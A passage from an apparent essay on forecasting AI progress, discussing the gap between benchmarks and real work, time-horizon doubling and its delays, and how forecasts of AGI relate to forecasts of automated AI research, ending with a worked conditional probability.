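Other reasons concern AI in general. Astral Codex Ten suggests that improving models may get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. Models may also need to keep learning in a way that written notes can't replace, and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress. Halstead raises the possibility that models will gain technical skill faster than honesty and sound reasoning. In that case, uplift could grow more slowly even while benchmark scores kept rising.

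Forecasts based on time horizons also depend on how well benchmarks represent real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a 33-fold gap between the two at OpenAI, while Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a 2- or 3-fold gap that isn't growing quickly. If horizons double every four months, a constant 3-fold gap would delay a milestone by about six months, and a constant 33-fold gap would delay it by about 20 months. A gap that kept growing would delay it much longer.

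### Asking about AGI, about research, or about both

A forecaster who asks only about AGI can miss the period when AI research speeds up. Suppose the forecast for AGI is 2034. Companies might automate research in 2028 and take six years to extend the gains to other work, or they might automate it in 2033 and reach AGI a year later. The forecast is the same in both cases, but in the first, governments would need rules for automated research by 2028. A definition of AGI that includes physical work makes this problem worse, because AI research could stop needing people long before robots can meet a requirement such as assembling a model car.

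Forecasts that cover only research have the opposite weakness, because the date of a superhuman AI researcher doesn't show when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job or when law firms will use it. Astral Codex Ten forecasts the delay between capability and use separately, and gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

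Forecasters could ask about both and add a conditional question: if a superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, how likely is TED-AI by the same date? TED-AI would also be able to do AI research, so the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply an answer. Someone who gives the researcher a 70% chance and TED-AI a 50% chance must put the conditional probability at

$$\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.71$$

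Someone who expects slow data collection in other fields could accept the 70% and still put the conditional probability close to zero.
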